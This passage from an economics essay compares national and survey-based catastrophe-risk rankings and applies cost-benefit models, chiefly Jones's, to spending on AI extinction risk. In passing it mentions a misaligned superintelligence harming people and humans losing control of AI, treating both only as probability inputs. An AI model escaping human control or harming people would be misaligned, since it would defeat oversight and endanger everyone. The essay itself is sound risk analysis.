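The register is more useful for planning than for setting a budget. Many disasters have similar consequences, such as power cuts and overcrowded hospitals, so the government keeps national stockpiles and response teams that help with several of them. Wiener wanted shared measures of this kind.

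### What a grid hides

A national power outage, the loss of drinking water and a pandemic all score 5 for impact on the British register. The top band has no upper limit, so two events in the same cell can differ enormously in expected loss. Suppose the band starts at £50 billion, and consider three invented events:

| Event | Chance in five years | Loss | Likelihood and impact scores | Expected loss | Cost of preventing it | Expected loss avoided per £1 |
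|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | £60 billion | 4 and 5 | £3.6 billion | £1 billion | £3.60 |
| B | 24% | £1,000 billion | 4 and 5 | £240 billion | £300 billion | £0.80 |
| C | 4% | £1,000 billion | 3 and 5 | £40 billion | £5 billion | £8.00 |

A and B share a cell, although B's expected loss is 67 times A's. C ranks below A, although C's expected loss is 11 times A's. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox described both kinds of error in 2008 and warned that a grid can do worse than choosing at random where severe events tend to be rare.

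The grid also leaves out costs, a fault that better scores would not fix. C is the best investment despite having the lowest score, and B is not worth preventing on these figures, even though it has the largest expected loss. Risk aversion could make B worth preventing. If national consumption were £3,000 billion and the whole loss fell in one year, a society with risk aversion of η = 2 would pay about £320 billion to remove B, slightly more than the cost.

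### Adding up yearly losses

Some agencies avoid shared cells by estimating losses in money. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) does so in its National Risk Index, which covers 18 natural hazards in every US county. FEMA's *Expected Annual Loss* gives the formula as the value exposed to a hazard, times the hazard's yearly frequency, times the share of value usually lost. If a flood strikes $10 billion of buildings once in fifty years and destroys 2 percent of their value, the expected loss is $4 million a year. FEMA counts each death, or every ten injuries, as $11.6 million, close to the $11 million that Martin and Pindyck use for a death.

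FEMA then adjusts for how vulnerable each community is and how well it could recover, and ranks communities against each other. The final score compares places, so only the dollar figures behind it can be used to compare a flood with an earthquake. Pandemics and AI are absent because FEMA included only natural hazards of the kind found in state disaster plans. Climate change is included only through its effect on weather hazards, and hazard frequencies come mostly from past records. FEMA launched a prototype index of projected future losses in December 2024 but took it down two months later, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *FEMA Removed Future Risk Index*.

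Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined whether officials could use the index to make decisions. GAO's *Disaster Risk* (2026) cites one clear success, in Maryland, where emergency planners used the data to identify communities with high coastal flood risk and poor transport. But some emergency managers found the index of minimal value, and GAO faulted FEMA for not explaining how to apply the results. GAO also asked for regular sensitivity analysis, which tests how much the results depend on the method. The Department of Homeland Security refused, partly because it planned no further updates to the index. That is a poor reason, because officials will keep using the existing scores. Without the analysis, they can't tell whether FEMA's ranks are as sensitive to the method as Martin and Pindyck's list is to η and δ.

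Switzerland has a broader index, described in the Federal Office for Civil Protection's *National Risk Analysis Methodology* (2026). For this index, 265 experts, two thirds of them from the public sector, assessed 44 hazards from rockfall to armed conflict. They estimated 12 kinds of damage and converted each into Swiss francs. A death counts as CHF 7.4 million, a minor injury as CHF 1,500, and a day without an essential supply as CHF 500 per person. If three million people lose an essential supply for three days, that counts as CHF 4.5 billion, as much as about 600 deaths.

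These prices roughly represent what society would pay to avoid one more unit of damage, so the Swiss method uses willingness to pay for each unit. It then multiplies by the number of units, a straight-line approximation that fails for non-marginal losses. Experts who are unsure of a number can choose a range instead, and the top range, more than 10,000 deaths, counts as 17,000. If they chose that range for an event that killed 1 percent of the Swiss population, about 90,000 people, the calculation would include only about a fifth of the deaths.

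Multiplying damage by frequency gives an expected loss per year. In the Federal Office for Civil Protection's *What risks is Switzerland exposed to?* (2026), a pandemic comes first and a winter electricity shortage second, well ahead of earthquakes. Flooding, windstorms, drought and heatwaves take four of the remaining places in the top ten, but climate change has no entry of its own, and neither does AI. (The office's web page on the same analysis gives a different top five, with power outages and drought instead of earthquakes and flooding.)

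Armed conflict could do as much damage as almost anything on the Swiss list, but it cannot appear in the top ten because the office considers the probability of deliberate acts too uncertain to estimate. The office instead rates their plausibility from 1 to 5, a score it cannot multiply by damage in francs. Martin and Pindyck had no better data on terrorism, but assigned it a rate of 0.04 so that they could compare it with everything else. A guessed rate can mislead, but omitting a rate can make war look less urgent than rockfall.

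A low position on such a list is also a bad reason to cut spending. The Swiss office's ranking, for example, measures only the risk that remains after prevention. The office stopped listing attacks on trains carrying hazardous materials because existing precautions had made them implausible.

### Asking people what worries them

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* uses a survey to rank risks for 2026, 2028 and 2036. For 2026, 18 percent of respondents chose geoeconomic confrontation, the use of trade and finance as weapons, as the top risk, and 14 percent chose armed conflict between states. For the later dates, the Forum ranks risks by how severe respondents expect them to be.

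AI's rank changes more than any other risk's between the two-year and ten-year horizons. Dawn's *Geo-economic confrontation emerges as top risk for 2026* (2026) reports that AI ranks 30th over two years and fifth over ten, and links the rise to worries about jobs, society and security. The first four risks on the ten-year list are extreme weather, biodiversity loss, critical changes to Earth's systems and misinformation, and pandemics are not in the top five (World Economic Forum, 2026).

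A respondent who fears mass unemployment and one who fears extinction could both rate AI as severe, so AI's fifth place does not show which danger respondents had in mind. Severity ratings also leave out likelihood and the cost of prevention. A government can use the survey to see which risks its citizens or business leaders might support action on, but not to justify spending a particular sum.

### Comparison with the economic rankings

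Martin and Pindyck's seven-threat calculation, which puts the mega-virus first, agrees with the Swiss index and is consistent with the British grid.

| Ranking | Unit | Pandemics | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin and Pindyck | share of consumption | first of seven | fifth at η = 2, second at η = 4 | not included |
| Willis and colleagues | no common unit | included, unranked | included, unranked | included, unranked |
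| UK Government | two scores from 1 to 5 | impact 5, likelihood 4 | assessed separately | assessed separately |
| FEMA | dollars a year, then ranks | not included | only as weather | not included |
| Federal Office for Civil Protection | francs a year | first | only as weather | not included |
| World Economic Forum | perceived severity over ten years | outside the top five | first three places are environmental | fifth |

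The agreement on pandemics is some evidence that they rank high, because Martin and Pindyck published before Covid-19 and used a very different method. But it does not show how large the risk is, since the Swiss office could place pandemics first even with a much lower death rate than Martin and Pindyck assumed.

The rankings disagree on climate change mainly because they cover different periods. If warming reduced GDP by an amount that grew linearly until 2100, only about 7 percent of the eventual yearly loss would have arrived after five years. A register that covers only five years would miss nearly all of that loss, even if its scores were accurate. Martin and Pindyck count all future losses, discounted, while the World Economic Forum's respondents look ten years ahead.

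AI is missing from the national lists because FEMA considers only natural hazards and the British government covers AI in a different document, so its absence is likewise not evidence that the risk is small. Only RAND and the World Economic Forum include AI alongside both climate change and pandemics, and neither gives a figure that an economist could compare with a cost.

### When to plan for the worst

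The British and Swiss governments leave the most extreme scenarios out of their scores. The Swiss office argues that very rare, very damaging events can dominate priorities without helping emergency planning. Leaving them out makes sense for an official deciding how many hospital beds to keep ready, but it excludes most of what Posner and Weitzman were worried about.

In a 2020 article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Sunstein argued for sometimes giving the worst outcome priority over the average. He examined the maximin rule, under which people choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. He called it a terrible rule for regulation in general, but described four conditions that could justify it. In two of them, ordinary cost-benefit analysis already recommends preventing the worst case, because it is either fairly likely or unlikely but bad enough to dominate the expected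 loss. The other two are fat-tailed risks and risks to which nobody can assign a probability. In those cases, an average may be little more than a guess, and society might never recover from the worst outcome. Sunstein would then consider paying to rule that outcome out, but he hesitates if this costs a great deal or gives up very large gains.

The main objection to maximin is that it ignores how unlikely the worst outcome is. In a 1975 example from the economist John Harsanyi, a person in New York is offered a dull job there and a much better one in Chicago. Under maximin, they should take the dull job because the flight to Chicago might crash. The rule also gives little guidance when prevention has a terrible worst case of its own, as when a ban on risky biological research stops scientists from finding a vaccine.

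Officials usually know something about the odds, even if they can't state an exact probability, and this is often enough. Suppose a new technology would raise everyone's consumption by 10 percent if it is safe and destroy 90 percent of consumption if it is not. Maximin rejects it at any probability of disaster above zero. Expected utility rejects it only if the probability is high enough:

| Risk aversion η | Probability of disaster above which society should refuse |
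|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 4 | about 1 in 4,000 |

As η rises, the threshold falls toward zero and the two rules converge. Including risk aversion therefore addresses much of Sunstein's concern about the worst outcome without ignoring the odds. At η = 2, officials would only need to judge whether the probability was above or below 1 percent to make this decision.

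## What the same methods say about AI on its own

Jones has tried to supply the figure for AI that the official rankings lack. In a 2025 paper, he considers how much a society should spend to make AI less likely to kill everyone. He had earlier considered how large a risk of extinction a society should accept in return for the growth AI might bring. Both papers rely on expected utility and the value of a statistical life (VSL), as Martin and Pindyck's work does.

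### The Covid-19 comparison

Jones compares AI with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP, mostly because people cut back their own activity, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. If giving up 4 percent of GDP was a reasonable response to Covid-19, a similar sacrifice might be reasonable for AI.

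Jones admits that the analogy has many limits. The pandemic was short, while he proposes spending on AI every year for a decade. Scaling up from 4 percent of one year's GDP for a 0.3 percent risk, a 1 percent risk would justify about 13 percent of one year's GDP, or 1.3 percent a year over ten years. Nobody knows whether 4 percent was the right amount, either. And 0.3 percent is roughly the share of people who died despite the precautions, while the benefit of the lost output was the deaths that the precautions prevented.

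Two economists who discussed the paper raised further doubts. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, points out that during Covid-19 people who stayed at home mainly protected themselves, and governments could give vaccines to their own citizens first. But no country can keep the benefit of preventing extinction to itself. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York notes in his discussion slides that the deaths and costs of Covid-19 were much clearer than those of an AI disaster. He suggests climate change as another comparison, and puts American spending on it at 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP.

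### The spending rule

Jones then derives a rule that does not depend on the pandemic. Suppose a person has an income of 1, spends a share f of it on safety and consumes the rest. At the end of the period everyone dies with probability p, which falls as f rises. If the person survives, the rest of their life is worth W units of utility. They choose f to maximise

u(1 − f) + (1 − p)W.

At the best f, the utility lost by spending slightly more equals the utility gained from the slightly lower risk. Let a be the elasticity of the risk with respect to spending, the term that Parson found missing from Posner's method. Let v be the value of remaining life in years of consumption, which is W divided by the utility of a year's consumption valued at the margin. The condition then becomes

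f/(1 − f) = a × p × v.

(Jones writes δ for the risk, η for the elasticity and s for the share spent, letters that have other meanings here.)

For v, Jones divides a VSL of $10 million by yearly consumption of $56,000 per person and gets about 180. He takes a 1 percent risk and an elasticity of 0.01, which he considers a cautious guess. With that elasticity, raising spending by 1 percent would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.9999 percent. The result is

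0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

Because the three terms multiply, a tenfold error in estimating the effectiveness of safety spending changes the result as much as a tenfold error in estimating the risk.

### From the rule to 15.8 percent of GDP

The elasticity changes as spending rises, so Jones also builds a fuller model in which the first dollars reduce risk the most and spending cannot remove some of the risk. He sets η at 2 and the time preference rate δ at 1 percent, and gives no weight to future generations in the main case.

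| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of that risk that money can remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the danger comes | 10 | 5–20 |

On the baseline figures, spending an entire year's GDP would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. Jones reports the following results:

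| Case | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| One year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 0.56% |

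He also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from the ranges above. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of runs and zero in 33 percent.

Spending nothing to reduce AI risk is optimal when the risk is low, when money does little to reduce it, or both. In Jones's model, optimal spending drops abruptly from 5.9 percent of GDP if 20 percent of the risk is removable to zero if only 10 percent is. It is also zero if the initial risk is 0.1 percent.

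### Ten years of spending at the price of one

Jones's percentages are higher than his assumptions justify. In the baseline case, spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP and lowers the risk of extinction by a third of a percentage point. After adjusting for ten years of aging and discounting, Jones values the average person's remaining life when the danger comes at about 120 years of consumption. Cutting the risk by a third of a point is therefore worth 0.4 years of consumption, about a quarter of what it costs. Jones himself values removing all the removable risk at only 60 percent of one year's GDP.

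Jones counts ten years of spending when he works out what the money achieves, but compares only one year's consumption with the value of a life when he works out what people give up. This mismatch makes safety look ten times cheaper than it is.

Correcting the cost has the same effect on the answer as dividing the risk by ten. The 15.8 percent figure is then right for a 10 percent risk of extinction, and 8.3 percent for a 5 percent risk. With the other inputs at their baseline values, the best amount to spend is zero for any risk below about 2.4 percent. Of the twelve cases Jones lists, only the one that counts a future generation still justifies any spending, at about 2.7 percent of GDP a year. The short calculation needs the same correction, because its 1.8 percent is a share of one year's consumption, or 0.18 percent a year for a decade.

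His conclusion holds if the typical AI researcher in the survey is right about the risk, since 5 percent is enough to justify very large spending. It also holds if spending reduces the risk much more effectively than he assumed. His baseline is pessimistic, because he assumes that spending a year's American GDP, about $31 trillion, would remove only a quarter of the risk. If a tenth of that sum would do as much, a society facing a 1 percent risk should spend about 2 percent of GDP a year.

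### What a government could justify

In talks, Jones has defended a smaller sum. In his October 2025 slides, *A.I. & Economic Growth*, he calls $100 billion a year, about a third of a percent of American GDP, easy to justify. He also admits that the simple VSL calculation ignores how effective the spending would be.

A government can assess spending $100 billion a year without guessing the elasticity, by calculating how much the money would have to lower the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. Over ten years, the spending comes to $1 trillion, or about $2,900 for each American. With Jones's value of a life ten years from now, the programme pays for itself if it lowers the risk by 0.04 percentage points, for example from 1 percent to 0.96 percent. That is a modest reduction, but it is about four times what the money would achieve under Jones's baseline assumptions.

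Shulman and Thornley make the same kind of case for catastrophes in general. They reject one prominent argument from the value of future generations because it would require people alive today to accept extreme sacrifices for small reductions in existential risk, and a democratic government couldn't follow it. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies smaller sacrifices, but the sums are still large. A programme that cut the risk of death for 340 million Americans by 0.1 percentage points would save 340,000 lives on average, worth $3.4 trillion at $10 million each.

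Governments don't behave as if they accepted this arithmetic. Chevalier examined American spending on asteroid defence, a good comparison because an asteroid could also kill everyone. In 2022 NASA's DART mission showed that a spacecraft could change an asteroid's path. She assumes that about $3 billion of spending halved the risk of a devastating impact, which implies a value of about $0.75 million for each American life, a tenth of the figure Jones uses. Her calculation treats asteroids that would destroy a city as if they would kill the whole country, and leaving out these smaller asteroids raises the implied value to about $1.2 million. If the spending also protects everyone else in the world, the value drops to around $50,000 a life, the same value Posner chose.

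Jones's figures describe what a society should spend, so low actual spending does not prove him wrong. To explain the gap, Chevalier suggests that people may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or may find very small probabilities hard to judge. She thinks such judgments are harder for AI, where nobody can check the probability. Other countries may also leave the cost of AI safety to the United States, as most already do with asteroids, and might take more risks with AI if the United States slowed down.

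### How much risk for how much growth

All these calculations take AI's arrival as given and cover only the cost of making it safer. But AI might also make people much richer and help them live longer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; final version 2024), Jones asks what risk of extinction would be worth taking for those gains.

In his simplest version, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year, but every year of using it carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Society should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. For an average American, a year of life is now worth about six years of consumption. How soon it reaches ten depends on risk aversion:

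- With logarithmic utility (η = 1), consumption has to grow 55-fold. That takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction is 33 percent.
- At η = 2, consumption has to grow by only 57 percent. That takes four and a half years, and the total risk is 4 percent.
- At η = 3, it takes about two and a half years, and the total risk is 2 percent.

The 33 percent figure is sensitive to the assumed risk. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the growth rate is only five times the risk. A year of life is already worth more than five years of consumption, so society should never start using AI, even with logarithmic utility. Poorer people would choose differently because extra consumption is worth more to them. At η = 2, a person who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption, and would still want to use AI at a yearly risk of 2 percent.

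In the fuller version, society takes the whole risk at once, when it adopts AI. The table gives the largest risk society should accept. Without AI, consumption in this version grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year.

| Risk aversion η | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
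| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

(In his August 2025 slides, Jones summarises the results for η of 2 or 3 as "2% or less", which matches only η = 3.)

The acceptable risk falls so sharply because utility has a ceiling when η is above 1. At η = 2, Jones's utility function is 7 − 1/C. An average American today has a utility of 6, and a person with infinite consumption would have 7. A society that could not get richer in any other way would accept a 1 in 7 chance of extinction to reach infinite consumption. But ordinary growth will also bring people closer to the ceiling, which halves the acceptable risk to 7 percent.

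Longer lives have no such ceiling. Jones discounts the future at 1 percent a year, and adding the 1 percent death rate gives a total discount rate of 2 percent, so a constant level of wellbeing is worth 50 years of present wellbeing. Halving the death rate lowers the total rate to 1.5 percent and raises the value to 67 years. A 25 percent chance of losing everything would reduce that value to 50 years again. A society should therefore accept a risk of up to about 25 percent for the longer lives alone, whatever its risk aversion, because deaths from disease and deaths from AI are, in Jones's phrase, "in the same units".

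Caring more about the future can strengthen this effect. When Jones lowers the discount rate until the longer lives AI brings make the future about eleven times as valuable, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent. If AI brings only wealth, a lower discount rate instead reduces the acceptable risk, from 2.6 to 0.9 percent at η = 3.

### Never, later or now

Those high figures come from comparing immediate use of AI with never using it. Jones mentions a third option, waiting until the technology is safer. In his model, at η = 2, if AI brings 10 percent growth and halves the death rate, delaying it by ten years loses only about 6 percent of the value of having it now. If the delay made AI safe, waiting would be the better choice whenever the immediate risk was above 6 percent, far below the 29 percent at which society should prefer to give up AI for ever. If AI did not lower the death rate,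 a ten-year delay would lose only 1.6 percent. Even the very patient society that would accept a 90 percent risk loses only about 5 percent by waiting ten years.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies*, a 2024 paper by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, also gives a reason for delay. Gradual adoption can be best when a technology's harm may be irreversible and society learns more about the danger over time. Jones's model doesn't include this kind of learning, so it leaves out part of the value of waiting. But the economist Joshua Gans has shown that faster adoption is generally better if people learn about the danger mainly by using the technology.

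Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, make a different argument for speed. If dangerous technologies already exist, faster progress may reduce the total risk by bringing solutions sooner and by making people rich enough to want more safety. Models like Jones's instead assume that the world is perfectly safe if technology stands still. Suppose that humanity faces a 0.1 percent chance of extinction every year without AI, and that AI would end this danger. At η = 2, with 10 percent growth and no change in the death rate, the risk worth taking roughly doubles, from 4.9 to 9.6 percent. The assumption that AI would end the danger is a strong one, because AI could itself create new weapons.

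Growiec and Prettner reach a much more cautious answer in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They set η at 1.5 and the discount rate at 3 percent, and assume that AI would raise growth to 30 percent a year. Even then, they find that society should develop AI only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28 percent. With the same values, Jones's formula gives a cutoff of about 15 percent. It would give 0.28 percent only if a year of life were worth about 400 years of consumption instead of six. Growiec and Prettner must therefore treat extinction as far worse than Jones does, or the gains from AI as far smaller.

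They also calculate what society should pay if nobody can stop AI. Even at a risk of about 1 percent, the bottom of the range of AI experts' estimates, society should give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year forever if this removed the risk entirely. A revised version from April 2026 still concludes that current efforts on AI safety are insufficient. The 10 percent figure is the value of complete safety, whether or not any amount of spending could achieve it.

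### Whether safety spending works

Li Gan (2026) writes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that no one has measured how much each dollar of safety research reduces the danger from AI. He relies instead on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a group that has proposed ways of slowing frontier AI. The group's worked example puts the chance of losing control of AI at 75 percent if development continues at full speed.

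In Gan's model, safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later system less dangerous. A company that used all its computing power for this research would halve the danger about every three months. The most advanced system in his scenario would need almost six halvings, or 17 months of research at that rate, to meet a strict safety limit. Development would take 18 months at full speed, and a rival's progress limits any delay to another 12, so the deadline is 30 months. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as he assumes, no policy could meet both the safety limit and the deadline.

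A second paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), examines whether a company should take computing power for safety from its customers or from its research on more capable systems. Taking it from research slows progress, which gives safety work more time but prolongs the danger from existing systems and makes customers wait for better ones. Taking it from customers sacrifices less if they can use most of the computing power that becomes free once development ends. In the main scenario, customers give up services worth about two months of normal use, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. If the initial chance is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent.

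Gan is far more optimistic about safety research than Jones. Gan assumes that devoting two months of AI services to it would remove about a third of the danger, while Jones assumes that spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter. Neither assumption is based on measurement. The gap is so wide that an analyst could justify spending nothing or several percent of GDP without changing the estimate of the risk.

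More money could also fail to reduce the danger, or even increase it. Lashkari observes that most proposals for making AI safer also affect how fast it develops, so the cost of safety is hard to separate from the cost of slower progress. He puts total AI investment at about 1 percent of American GDP, a small fraction of what Jones would spend on safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. Giving each company more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but it can make a disaster more or less likely, depending on the size of the market. When the market is large enough, companies race even though they expect winning to leave them worse off. A commenter on the forum post *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* worries that $100 billion a year could do net harm,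 since people working on AI risk already accuse each other of making it worse.

In *i think we will be ok*, Gans argues that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its development dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. He is probably right about the incentives of companies and governments. For society as a whole, though, Jones's model implies that a ten-year delay is as bad as a 1.6 to 6 percent chance of extinction when η is 2. The delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than that.

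### Guessed probabilities

The estimates of the risk are opinions too. Lashkari lists several reasons to distrust the survey of AI researchers, including overconfidence and the framing of the questions. He quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, who complained that many of the questions took the perspective of people already worried about extinction. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without asking whether it would have a reason to. Gans thinks it might not, because people wouldn't want to threaten a system they found so valuable. His argument doesn't cover the other danger in Jones's papers, someone using AI to make a lethal virus, and Gans agrees that malicious users deserve more attention.

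Jones responds to the charge of guesswork by arguing that his conclusion doesn't need a precise figure. He told Gilson that he couldn't give the exact number, but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He bases this on his simulations, where large spending is usually optimal even though they include low risks and ineffective remedies. He also said that a risk that is "there and not zero" is reason enough to act, because life is so valuable. That claim is inconsistent with his own model, in which the optimal spending against a 0.1 percent risk is zero.

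The simulations are a better defence, but they average the best amounts to spend in 10 million imaginary worlds. That average is not the best amount for a government that has to choose before it knows which world it is in. Such a government should compare the cost of each dollar with its average benefit across all the worlds. If the full cost of ten years' spending is counted, the first dollar brings an average benefit of about 50 cents over Jones's main ranges, where the risk is between 0 and 2 percent. Jones also tried a range of 0 to 10 percent, with an average close to the survey's lower median, and on that range the first dollar brings about $2.60.

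## Entering AI in the same list as climate change

Martin and Pindyck's seven catastrophes do not include AI, but their formulas can take an eighth, given an arrival rate and a loss. The row below is only an illustration that applies their method to assumed inputs, and it does not appear in any of their papers.

### An eighth row

This example assumes that η is 2 and that AI has a 0.1 percent chance of killing everybody each year, or about 1 percent over ten years, which is Jones's baseline. With s = 7, a death is as bad as a fall in consumption to one eighth of its original level, so extinction counts as an 87.5 percent loss of consumption for everyone.

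A fall to one eighth raises 1/C from 1 to 8, an increase of seven. AI's weight x, the yearly rate at which it reduces welfare, is therefore 0.001 × 7 = 0.007. The weights of the seven original threats add up to 0.0136, so r − X is 0.04 − 0.0136 = 0.0264 without AI and 0.0194 with it. The benefit B of averting AI is 0.007/0.0194 = 0.36, which corresponds to a WTP of 26 percent.

That figure holds if the event can recur, like every other catastrophe in the model, so that consumption could fall to one eighth and later to one sixty-fourth. Because extinction can happen only once, B for extinction is 0.007/(0.0264 + 0.001) = 0.255, and WTP is 20 percent.

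| Catastrophe | WTP without AI on the list | WTP with AI, once only | WTP with AI, recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction | – | 20.3% | 26.5% |
| Mega-virus | 15.9% | 18.5% | 20.5% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 8.6% | 10.2% | 11.4% |
| Floods | 6.1% | 7.2% | 8.1% |
| Storms | 5.1% | 6.0% | 6.8% |
| Climate | 4.8% | 5.7% | 6.4% |
| Bioterrorism | 4.7% | 5.5% | 6.2% |
| Earthquakes | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1.5% |

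AI comes first in both versions because of two assumptions in Martin and Pindyck's equation. The first is that everyone who would have lived later counts as dead too, so the 20 percent already includes future generations, at a discount. The second is that the danger lasts forever. If it ended after ten years, as Jones supposes, WTP would be 5.8 percent, and AI would rank below the mega-virus, nuclear terrorism and floods.

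Whether society should avert the AI risk depends on the cost, which nobody knows. In the version where the event can happen only once, society should pay to eliminate the risk if that costs less than about 15 percent of consumption a year. If the event could recur, the limit is 18 percent.

### The effect on climate

Adding AI can also change the decision on climate. Under the selection rule at η = 2, society should avert a threat if its weight x, divided by the cost K, exceeds 0.04 minus the total weight of all the threats that would otherwise remain, including the one being tested. For the original seven threats, x is λ/(β − 1).

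For climate change, λ is 0.004 and β is 4, so x is 0.00133. A 4 percent tax gives a K of 0.0417, and the score is 0.0320. Without AI on the list, society averts the other five threats but not climate change or earthquakes, so the bar is 0.0384 and climate change fails. If AI is added and society does nothing about it, the bar drops by 0.007 to 0.0314, and climate change narrowly passes. If society averts the AI risk, the bar returns to 0.0384 and climate change fails again.

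| Treatment of the AI risk | Bar for climate (score 0.0320) | Value of averting climate (cost 4%) |
|---|---|---|
| Not on the list | 0.0384 | 3.4% |
| Averted | 0.0384 | 3.4% |
| Ignored, can recur, 0.1% a year | 0.0314 | 4.1% |
| Ignored, happens once, 0.1% a year | 0.0334 | 3.8% |
| Ignored, happens once, 0.2% a year | 0.0308 | 4.2% |
| Ignored, happens once, 0.1% a year, and the dead have no stake in climate | 0.0394 | 3.3% |

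So a government could change its mind about climate without learning anything new about it, because the value of one project depends on which other dangers the government has decided to accept. But this result is very sensitive to the assumed AI risk. If an AI catastrophe can recur, climate qualifies for the list only when the AI risk is above 0.09 percent a year, just below the assumed 0.1 percent. Even then, adding climate is worth only as much as a 0.08 percent rise in consumption. If the catastrophe is extinction, which can happen only once, the AI risk has to reach about 0.15 percent a year, so the assumed 0.1 percent is too low for climate to qualify.

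The last row of the table is the most damaging. Martin and Pindyck count a dead person as someone living on an eighth of what they would have consumed. Warming then takes a share of that eighth, and the loss counts heavily because consumption is already so low. This is why an AI risk makes climate policy look more valuable. If the dead instead lose nothing from warming and pay no taxes, an extinction risk makes future benefits less certain, as it does in Growiec and Prettner's work, and climate moves slightly further from a place on the list. The second treatment is surely more sensible. Converting deaths into lost consumption works well enough for measuring how bad a pandemic is, but it should not be used to decide what else to do for people who no longer exist.

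If climate change already belongs on the list, adding AI also doesn't change that. Climate change already belongs there at a cost of 3 percent or with Bilal and Känzig's damage estimates.

### What the probabilities rest on

Climate probabilities come from physics and records. Measurements of past and present temperatures narrow the estimates of how strongly the planet responds to carbon dioxide, and economists estimate damage from what happened in warmer years. These estimates can be badly wrong, as the Kotz team's were, but researchers traced much of that problem to one country's data and recalculated the result, which nobody can do with a survey answer. The difference is one of degree, since Martin and Pindyck's λ of 0.004 for a climate catastrophe was also a judgement.

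The probabilities for AI come from asking people. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports that he spoke after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk at about 50 percent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if governments do not regulate AI and companies do not slow down together.

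People who volunteer an estimate in public may be unusually worried, so panels are a better guide. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey of experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. If AI progress is slow, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans by 2030, the figures for the same years are 1, 5 and 10 percent.

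The panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe of that size from any cause, which is the closest anyone has come to ranking AI against other causes in one unit. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert puts that chance at 15 percent by 2100 and attributes about two thirds of it to AI. If progress is slow, AI's share is about 30 percent.

Other groups are much further apart. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports estimates from 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned participants, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent.

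The next table converts these forecasts into yearly rates, assuming the danger stays constant over the 75 years until 2100. It then gives the WTP in the once-only version, with the other seven threats present.

| Forecast | Yearly rate | WTP if everybody dies | WTP if a tenth of people die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, 0.12% by 2100 | 1 in 62,000 | 0.4% | – |
| Panel experts, slow progress, 2% by 2100 | 1 in 3,700 | 6.6% | 0.7% |
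| Panel experts, rapid progress, 10% by 2100 | 1 in 710 | 26% | 3.4% |
| Concerned experts, 20% by 2100 | 1 in 340 | 41% | – |
| Hubinger, at least 10% in ten years | 1 in 95 | 67% | – |

AI could rank first or last on the list, depending on whom the analyst believes. The panel's figures also don't separate smaller catastrophes from extinction, because they cover any event that kills more than a tenth of humanity. If the event killed only a tenth, willingness to pay would be roughly an eighth to a tenth of the figure for extinction.

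### The case against the survey numbers

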